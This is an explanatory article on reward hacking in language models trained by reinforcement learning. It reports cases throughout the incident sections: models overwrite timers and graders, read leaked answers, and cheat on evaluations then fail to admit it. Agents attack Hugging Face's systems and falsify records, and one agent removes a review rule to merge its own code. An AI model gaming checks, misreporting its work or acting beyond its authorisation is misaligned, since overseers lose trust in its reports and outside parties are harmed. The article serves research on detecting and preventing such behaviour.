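# Reward hacking in language models trained by reinforcement learning, and what it implies for alignment

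## What is reward hacking, and in what sense has it returned?

Reward hacking is getting a high score from a reward or an evaluation in a way its designers did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training software by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use reinforcement learning heavily on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The scoring programs have flaws, and models have learned to exploit them to score well without doing the task.

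Researchers saw the same failure years ago in agents that played video games or controlled simulated robots. Its return is odd in that a current language model can usually describe what the task was for, whereas the old agents had no information about what their designers wanted.

### How the training works

The *policy* is the model treated as a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. The *reward* is the number a response receives. The *update* is a small adjustment to the model's parameters that makes higher-reward responses more likely and lower-reward responses less likely. The *verifier*, or grader, is the program or model that decides whether to accept a response. In the simple loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes for reasoning tasks, the model writes several answers to one question, the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each, and the update follows.

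DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described a large run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 responses to each. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of the 16 responses to that question, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The advantage determines how much the update raises or lowers the response's probability. If the verifier gives a reward of 1 to four of the 16 responses and 0 to the rest, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If one of the four accepted responses passed by a trick, its advantage is also about +1.7, because the calculation uses only the rewards.

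The reward has to be a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for what the designers want, because nobody can measure what they want directly at this scale. DeepSeek's first run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or more than five million responses. A program can check that many final answers, but it can't as easily check whether the reasoning behind each one was sound, and DeepSeek did not try to score that. It rewarded the final answer and some formatting, and put no constraint on the content of the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names two more familiar proxies, user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a stand-in for working code.

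### A boat that never finished the race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) provides the standard illustration, an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect racing performance well enough. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

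Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Among people trying to win the race, those who race better tend to score more points, but a search for points alone can find ways to score highly without racing well.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five practical research problems. It describes reward hacking as a case in which the objective a designer writes down has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". *Specification gaming* is a broader term. A DeepMind post of that name (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses it for any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, such as a student copying homework answers. Reward hacking is the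 kind of specification gaming in which the stated objective is a score.

Both definitions depend on intention, which makes borderline cases hard to classify. Krakovna and colleagues place welcome and unwelcome surprises on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Their example of a welcome surprise is Move 37, which astonished human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game against Lee Sedol. Like a reward hack, the move was unplanned, but it is considered a triumph. In practice this difficulty arises less often than one might fear, because cases like the boat circling a lagoon in flames are clearly unwelcome.

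### From programmed rewards to learned ones

The boat dates from a period when the reward was a game's own score or a few lines of code, and agents found exploits by trial and error. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples, some of which involved bugs in physics simulators. They argued that even these examples are relevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs, because the underlying mistake was a false assumption about the setting. The designers had probably made it without noticing, and designers of real systems do the same. Amodei and colleagues had also expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, because a more capable agent has more strategies available and a more complicated system has more places where one of them could work.

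One proposed cure was to stop writing rewards by hand. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Applied to language models, the idea is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which response people will prefer, and the policy then trains against those predictions. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

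$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* the policy's response and *r* the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy has moved from the policy it started as, π_ref, and β sets the price of moving.

The weak point is *r*. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and it comes to reward whatever happened to accompany approval in them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) mentions an authoritative tone and formatting as examples. Training to increase *r* will produce more of both, whether or not the content improves. The people who give the feedback also make mistakes. In one of DeepMind's examples, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera,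 and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp.

These problems persist. In April 2026 OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward model it had built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. Rogero recounts that the reward model scored responses that mentioned mischievous creatures higher than similar responses that didn't, and that OpenAI then trained new models on some of the results. DeepSeek had already kept neural reward models out of R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking of such models in large runs. It needed a reward model for general helpfulness, but used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use may lead to hacking.

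### And back to programmed ones

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) removes the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. It kept most of the RLHF objective but replaced the learned score *r(x, y)* with a function *v(x, y)* that returns a fixed reward if the answer passes a check and zero otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, checked by comparing final answers, and instructions with constraints that a program could test. DeepSeek also used programming problems, checked against prepared test cases.

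Developers expected these checks to be harder to fool. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based rewards wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". This was reasonable as a comparison with reward models, because a confident tone can't turn a wrong number into the right one. The method also worked. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model from the 10,400-step run, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the absence of reward-model error as RLVR's key advantage, and states that "the only failure mode" is a solution that passes verification without being correct.

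That one failure mode covers many cases. A test suite tries only a handful of the vast number of possible inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes verifiers that run only the visible tests, or that accept printed output as evidence of correctness, and either can reward code that does not implement the function. Both are ordinary programming defects that a careful engineer could fix.

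A verifier can also run exactly as its programmer meant and still check too little. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles in which they had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR tended to skip the rule and list the label of each individual train. The list sorts the given trains correctly, which is all that the verifier looked at, so it passed. Helff and colleagues found the shortcut in GPT-5 and Olmo3 and not in models without RLVR, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. (The comparison is suggestive at best about causes, since those models differ in much else.)

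An *accepted error* is a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. In common usage, a single accepted error can count as reward hacking. A stricter definition, which Wang and colleagues take from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, requires that optimising the proxy lowers performance on the true objective. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats rising reward with falling real performance as the sign of reward hacking.

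The strict and loose definitions can give different answers. Suppose a model's correct responses rise from 40 to 60 per cent of the total during training, while its accepted errors rise from zero to 5 per cent. The model got better at the task, so this is not hacking under the strict definition, but it is under the loose one. By the end, the verifier accepts 65 of every 100 responses, and 5 of those 65 are errors, so the *hacked share* is about 8 per cent. A developer who watched only the reward would see a healthy curve and miss the errors.

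Reward hacking has returned only in a fairly narrow sense, since exploits of learned rewards never stopped. RLVR brought back the situation of the boat, in which a fixed program computes the score and training finds behaviour that the programmer did not foresee.

The policy has changed a great deal in the meantime. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in June 2025, says the older cases look like limits of capability. The CoastRunners agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. Language models, by contrast, can describe the behaviour their developers want. When OpenAI's o3 was asked ten times whether one of its own cheating plans fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. A model that knows what its designers wanted can still learn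 to hack the reward, because the training update responds to the score, and the score depends on that knowledge only if somebody has found a way to build it in.

### What a caught cheat is evidence of

METR follows common usage in calling any cheating on its tests reward hacking, but it notes in a footnote that the model earns no reward for its score on them. METR reads the cheating as a sign that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned reward. The tests are presumably similar enough to the training tasks for the behavior to carry over.

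This is a plausible inference, but METR did not observe the training. Other factors, some of which METR raises, may also contribute. A model may treat a test as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge, or seeing the scoring code may prompt it to consider bypassing it. Outside testers can report an *exploit rate*, the fraction of test runs in which a model uses an unintended route to a high score. Measuring a hacked share is harder because it requires access to the training records and a check on the responses that is stricter than the verifier.

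A further claim is that a model pursues reward as an aim. *Reward-seeking* means conditioning behaviour on what the model believes its grader rewards, and exploits in training do not establish it. In DeepSeek's procedure, the model never reads the reward, which only scales the update. A policy can learn to circle a lagoon, or to write code that handles only the test inputs, without any internal representation of points or graders, because the updates reinforced whatever had scored. Early writing tended to blur this distinction. Amodei and colleagues, for example, warned that an agent which has found an easy way to high reward "won't be inclined to stop", as if the agent wanted the reward. Reward-seeking is a possibility worth testing in language models, and Rogero cites a first experiment on o3 whose results suggest it.

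The difference matters most when the grader changes. A model with a fixed habit of writing code only to pass the tests would keep doing so after learning that a new grader penalises it, whereas a reward-seeking model would immediately switch to whatever the new grader rewarded. If that was honest work, a tester who looked only at the model's behaviour under the new grader would find nothing wrong.

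## What have language models been caught doing?

METR tests how much new models can do without human help on tasks in software development and AI research. Its most detailed early record of cheating concerns o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scoring program works out the correct result, times the kernel, and checks that the kernel's output matches. According to METR, instead of doing the computation, o3's code searched the running program for the correct result, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the real running time, so the kernel seemed almost infinitely fast.

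In another task, o3 returned an object that redefined equality so that it matched any answer it was compared with. In a third, o3 had to produce a system that solves programming-contest problems, and it replaced the function that grades the solutions with one that always reports success. o3 explained all of these tricks in its output and in code comments.

### How often o3 cheated

METR tested an early version of o3 on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in AI, and HCAST, a much larger set of mostly software tasks. It counted the following hacks, and saw similar results with the version that OpenAI released.

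| Tasks | Runs with a hack | Share | What o3 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a finetuning script (RE-Bench) | 21 of 21 | 100% | Computed the answer in advance and stored it, so the script looked fast |
| Build a contest-problem solver (RE-Bench) | 12 of 28 | 43% | Replaced the evaluator, or looked for leaked solutions |
| Write a fast kernel (RE-Bench) | 6 of 24 | 25% | Overwrote the timer, or copied the grader's answer |
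| All of RE-Bench | 39 of 128 | 30% | |
| All of HCAST | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% | |

All 39 RE-Bench hacks occurred on three tasks. METR inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, and when it found a hack, it read every other run on that task. This turned up far more cases, because many attempts at cheating had failed and didn't produce high scores. Looking for unusually high scores doesn't work on HCAST, where the score can't go above 1 and a successful cheat looks like any other pass, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's output and flag suspicious runs for a person to review.

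o3 hacked about 40 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR's main suggestion is that on RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also prompt the model to think of bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different *scaffolding* (the software that lets a model use tools and take actions), so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

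METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. On the finetuning-script task, it ran the model 20 times with each of five prompts and counted how often the first response laid out a plan to hack. The rate was 80 per cent with the original prompt and stayed the same when METR added "Please do not cheat". It was 70 per cent with "Please do not reward hack" and 95 per cent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The fifth prompt told o3 that Stanford researchers would use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease and asked it to take no shortcuts, and the rate was again 70 per cent.

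Twenty runs are too few to support conclusions about the differences between the prompts, including the odd 95 per cent result. The gap between 80 and 70 per cent is only two runs, and the true rate behind 16 hacks in 20 could be anywhere from just under 60 to just over 90 per cent.

None of the added sentences stopped the cheating on this one task. The result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when the stakes are real, since METR expected the Alzheimer's story to look contrived to the model.

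If o3 had merely misunderstood the task, clearer instructions should have helped. Its ten "no" answers about whether its plan fitted the user's intention point the same way, but they concerned the kernel task. On some other tasks o3 reliably judged that its hacks were in line with what the user wanted. People who attempted METR's tasks earned more money for better scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. (They also had simpler options, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions used them.)

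### Asking the model afterwards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. In these evaluations, a model must hack its way to a "flag", a string of letters and numbers somewhere in a simulated computer environment. The model may hack only within a stated scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by acting outside that scope or breaking an explicit rule.

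AISI tested five models on cybersecurity evaluations, and all five cheated in some runs. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports 475 runs per model. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6, GPT-5.5 in 11.4, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8, or about one run in nine overall. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer.

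AISI had misconfigured one evaluation, which left it with no solution. The model kept going, and wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure infrastructure.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The tests are too different for a comparison with o3's ten out of ten to show a decline in honesty. METR asked about a single flagrant plan, while AISI asked about long runs of a hacking task, where a model could be honestly confused about what was in scope. When the models acknowledged an action that AISI counted as cheating, they often described it as allowed, and AISI accepts that some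 of this may be real misunderstanding.

In AISI's study, the chain of thought was also less informative than it had been for o3. In 2025 METR wrote a classifier to spot reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it over 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. METR reviewed the flagged reasoning, which closely resembled what o3 was writing openly in its output. The models AISI studied often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely produced any reasoning for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead anyway.

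### When cheating spoils the measurement

In an account from late 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the view that whether a model understood it was cheating hardly matters when measuring its capability. NIST defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of which rules the prompt spelled out, because a test that can be solved in an unintended way may not measure what people think it measures. Unintended solutions can also make comparisons unfair, since a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions may lose to one that doesn't.

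In several of NIST's examples, models looked up the answers. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models using search tools to find answers to benchmark questions. Many of the benchmarks were on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and blocking access to it lowered the models' performance by about 15 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, agents searched the project's version history and found information about later versions of the code. The practice seems to have continued on harder tests. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit in which Cursor, a maker of coding tools, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model judged that 63 per cent of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix.

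BrowseComp tests a model's ability to find obscure information on the web. Anthropic found in March 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking this benchmark, then looked for the answer key online and decoded it. Rogero reports two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

This had almost no effect on the score. Anthropic's correction to the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release, lists 11 cases in which an improved detection method flagged unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of the test. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

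Three months later, cheating made METR's (2026) measurement of the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly useless. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. On one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

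METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting these attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

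The right number depends on whether Sol could have solved those tasks without cheating. If it couldn't, they should count as failures, but otherwise the low figure understates its ability. Anthropic settled this question for its 11 BrowseComp cases by rerunning them. It remained open for Sol, and METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

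### Cheating outside the test

In June 2025, METR described the cheating it had seen as "relatively benign (if annoying)". A more serious case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. Some of its tasks may have no known solution, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. The agents rarely gave up on these 198 tasks. They were supposed to work separately but had found a way to leave one another messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed in these messages came from the unsolved 198.

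OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, but that explains how the attack began better than why it continued. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, separately investigated the agents' behaviour and found that within about four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave in their chain of thought for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would reject a flag if the agent had plainly cheated to get it, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. Many agents had held the correct flag for days while they kept attacking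 Hugging Face, and continuing the attack did not improve their scores.

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Some recognised the problem and carried on, much like the models in AISI's tests. One wrote that attacking an outside company with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution. Agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done to make their cheating look legitimate. Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and most of this effort went into getting past the scorer.

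The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the internal model behind most of the activity, delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, restricted internet access in its test environments and put more computing power into monitoring chains of thought.

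OpenAI also checked the training records, which outside testers usually can't do. It found that similar cheating, including searches for hidden files and evaluation code, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the July behaviour. METR and Redwood could not confirm this, because their investigation covered only the agents' conduct during that week and relied on about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI.

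On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and it found that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. It catalogued 19 such actions.

Few users set their agents impossible hacking problems, so these incidents are a poor guide to everyday work. In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research lab, published a study of *overselling* and *monitor evasion* in real coding sessions. An agent oversells when it misrepresents its success, and evades monitoring when it weakens the checks on its work without permission. Rogero reports that nearly 2 per cent of the sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection, contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. One agent removed the rule requiring someone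 else to approve changes, merged its own unreviewed code, and then restored the rule.

These cases fit the term "reward hacking" only loosely, since the user was not scoring the agent. The 2 per cent figure is an unreliable estimate of how often a typical user would see such behaviour. Almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules for an agent to break.

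### Why the counts don't add up to a rate

How often language models cheat depends greatly on the test. Cheating barely changed Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, but according to METR figures that Rogero cites, the model tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark.

Figures from late 2026 for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, vary almost as much. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives its rate as 4.1 per cent on a tracker from the security company Gray Swan. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11 per cent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which the rate is about 30 per cent. Rankings may be a little more consistent than rates,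 since Gray Swan and CheatBench both put the Grok and Gemini models they tested above 50 per cent.

A model may also behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. In November 2026 peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a deliberately tempting shortcut, and the model took it 34 per cent of the time. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low rate on a recognisable test will be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

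Some cheating also goes unnoticed. METR ran both of its detection methods over the same set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting high scores found three hacks and the monitoring model found four, but two were the same, so together they found five. Inspecting high scores caught two of the monitor's four hacks. If the methods miss cases independently, that method probably catches about half of all hacks, and since it caught three, the true total would be about six. But the estimate rests on very few hacks, and independence is an optimistic assumption, because a hack that doesn't raise the score and that the model never mentions could easily escape both methods.

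It is also hard to measure how good a monitor is. METR (2025) noted that no public collection of realistic incidents with reliable labels existed for testing monitors, and released 10,919 labelled transcripts to help fill the gap. AISI checked its monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, but still presents its rates as lower bounds. Human reviewers can miss things too. peralice at first mistook some of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grader errors because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. On closer inspection, the account was false, and the code used different numbers from those in the model's account.

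Even with a complete transcript, people can disagree about what counts as reward hacking. In many runs of the contest-problem task, o3 wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training may have instilled the habit, but said it was unclear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. In another RE-Bench task, which allowed only a small set of programming operations, models often used forbidden ones and scored very well. METR left this task out of the RE-Bench total because it couldn't tell whether the models were breaking the rule to raise their scores or had forgotten it. Including the task would probably have raised the total above 30 per cent.

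## How does training on checkable tasks teach a model to exploit the checker?

Training teaches a model to exploit its checker the same way it teaches the model to solve problems. The update makes every accepted response more likely, including any that passed by a trick. The trick then tends to appear more often in later batches, where it earns reward again. A single accidental success can start this process, but at least one is necessary because the update can only reinforce what the model has already produced.

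Training reinforces an undetected hack most strongly on problems that the model rarely solves honestly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, calculate this effect for *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), DeepSeek's method of comparing each response with the others to the same question. If the hack is one of 12 responses out of 16 that pass, its advantage is about 0.56. If it is the only one that passes, its advantage is 3.75, nearly seven times as large.

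### Where accepted errors come from

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes three kinds of verifier, all of which can accept wrong work. Answer checkers compare a final answer with a reference, execution-based checkers run the response (against unit tests, for example), and model-based verifiers use a language model as the judge.

For code, the obvious source of error is an incomplete test suite, and the gaps may cluster in a few places. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) estimates that repairing the tests for 18 of its 250 training tasks would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded passes. (Some of those 18 may be cases where the stricter tests used for comparison were themselves at fault.)

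Other checks are shallow. A checker may accept any number close enough to the right one, to allow for rounding, or it may check only the end of a response and not the steps before it.

In some environments, a response can interfere with the check itself. Li and colleagues trained models in two of these. In one, the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it writes the target into its own solution file. The usual hack is to replace the target with whatever the expression equals. In the other, the model solves programming problems and can define its own version of the function that runs the tests, which the grader then runs. o3 used a similar exploit when it stole the scorer's stored answer, since its code could reach the grader's data.

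Models used as judges also make errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a single token (a word or piece of a word) fooled a model acting as judge. It also cites a comparison on mathematics problems in which model-based verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers, but were easier to hack and led to worse results after training. The fixed set had not been produced by a model under pressure to fool the verifier.

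### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Training can still favour correct answers when the verifier makes random mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and, at random, 20 per cent of wrong ones. Any correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.9, and any wrong answer earns 0.2, so training favours the correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the general result that training eliminates wrong answers as long as the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The noise mainly affects how long this takes.

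Now suppose that the 20 per cent are all of one recognisable type, which the verifier always accepts. The initial error rate is the same, but this type of wrong answer always earns 1, slightly more than a correct answer does. The model can also raise the error rate by producing more of these answers.

Egashira and colleagues tested this difference by training two small open models on sums with decimals, such as "332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756", and adding errors to a perfect verifier. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Errors that the models could learn to trigger did more damage. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word. Their reasoning stayed mostly correct, but their accuracy leveled off below what they reached with a perfect verifier. When the verifier instead accepted any response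 containing "python", the models began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it usually accompanied good answers. The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the results. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within some distance of the true value. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the true value lowered the initial error rate, but the results were worse.

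Rejecting correct answers was less harmful, though it also taught models to evade the verifier. One verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen, a Chinese model, learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

These errors were planted, and errors in real test suites may do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* argues that a weak suite usually still separates right from wrong solutions on average, and so predicts that training won't amplify the suite's errors. In part of its data, wrongly rewarded passes declined slightly. An exploitable verifier therefore makes growth in hacking possible, but whether it happens depends on other factors.

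### When reward rises and correctness falls

Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin analyse that question mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They divide responses into correct responses (G), incorrect responses that the verifier accepts (hacks, H), and rejected responses (N). They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response. They also assume that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which small parameter changes raise that reward fastest. Real training takes finite steps based on noisy estimates of the gradient, so the results describe an idealised version of it.

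Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and *q* the hacked share of accepted responses. The probability of a correct response is then *p*(1 − *q*). Training maximises *p*, which has the same value whether the accepted responses are all correct or all hacks. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, the probability of a correct response changes at the rate

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p \;-\; p\,\dot q.$$

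The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and the second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted responses are hacks. Proposition 3.1 states that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if the correctness lost exceeds the correctness gained at some moment.

For example, suppose that the checker accepts 80 per cent of responses (*p*) and that 25 per cent of those are hacks (*q*), so 60 per cent of all responses are correct. If *p* then rises by one point and *q* by two, the first change adds about 0.75 points to the share of correct responses and the second removes about 1.6. That share falls to roughly 59 per cent even though the reward has gone up.

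The next question is what makes *q* grow. Moya and his co-authors track *z*, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct responses, which rises whenever *q* does. For each group of responses, let *s̄* be the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Proposition 3.2 rests on the equation

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} \;+\; \underbrace{q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

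The hacked share grows exactly when the sum in the brackets is positive.

*Hack bias* arises because hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. It is never negative, and if nothing else changes, it grows as hacks become more common, which creates a feedback loop.

*Correctness-to-hack leakage* measures how much learning to do the task also favours hacks. Suppose rejected responses tend to be short, correct ones longer and hacks longest of all. An update that favours correct responses over rejected ones then teaches the model to write longer responses, which favours hacks most, so leakage is positive. If the features that make a response correct also set it apart from a hack, leakage is negative and can outweigh the hack bias.

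A small simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses per prompt shows how the two terms oppose each other. With the standard settings, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4*q*, where *q* is the share of accepted responses that were hacks. Hacks would therefore initially gain on correct responses only if *q* was more than a quarter. When *q* started at 10 per cent, reward and correctness rose together. At 30 per cent, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout.

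The starting share of hacks did not determine the outcome by itself, however. With hacks at 30 per cent, changing only the features of the *rejected* responses could make correctness fall almost from the start or prevent the fall altogether. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that an error rate measured before training is a poor predictor of the outcome of training.

### Why one trick can outgrow many skills

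The simplest case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* has one prompt and one response of each kind. Each response has its own adjustable score, or *logit*, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the three logits into probabilities. The log odds of the hack against the correct response then change at the rate

$$\dot z = (1-p)\,(P_{\text{hack}} - P_{\text{correct}}).$$

Training widens the gap between the two accepted responses in favour of whichever is already more common. If the model answers correctly 30 per cent of the time and hacks 1 per cent of the time, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.30, which is negative, so the hack becomes rarer relative to the correct answer. On this account, a model that is reasonably good at its task should be at little risk of learning a rare hack.

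The picture can change if the trick works everywhere. As an illustration that goes beyond the paper, take 100 prompts with the same starting probabilities. Each prompt has its own logits for its correct and rejected responses, but a single logit controls the hack on all 100. Training maximises the average reward over the prompts. Each correct answer gets a push from its own prompt only, which counts for a hundredth of the average, whereas every prompt pushes up the hack. The rate becomes

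$$\dot z = (1-p)\left(P_{\text{hack}} - \frac{P_{\text{correct}}}{100}\right).$$

The comparison is now 0.01 against 0.003, so the hack gains. It keeps gaining, because *P*<sub>correct</sub>/100 can never exceed 0.01 and the hack only becomes more common.

The example exaggerates by assuming that solving one problem teaches the model nothing about the others. If each honest skill helped with four of the 100 prompts, the comparison would be 0.01 against 0.012, and the hack would lose at first. The outcome depends on how widely the hack applies compared with the honest skills, and on how often the model tries each.

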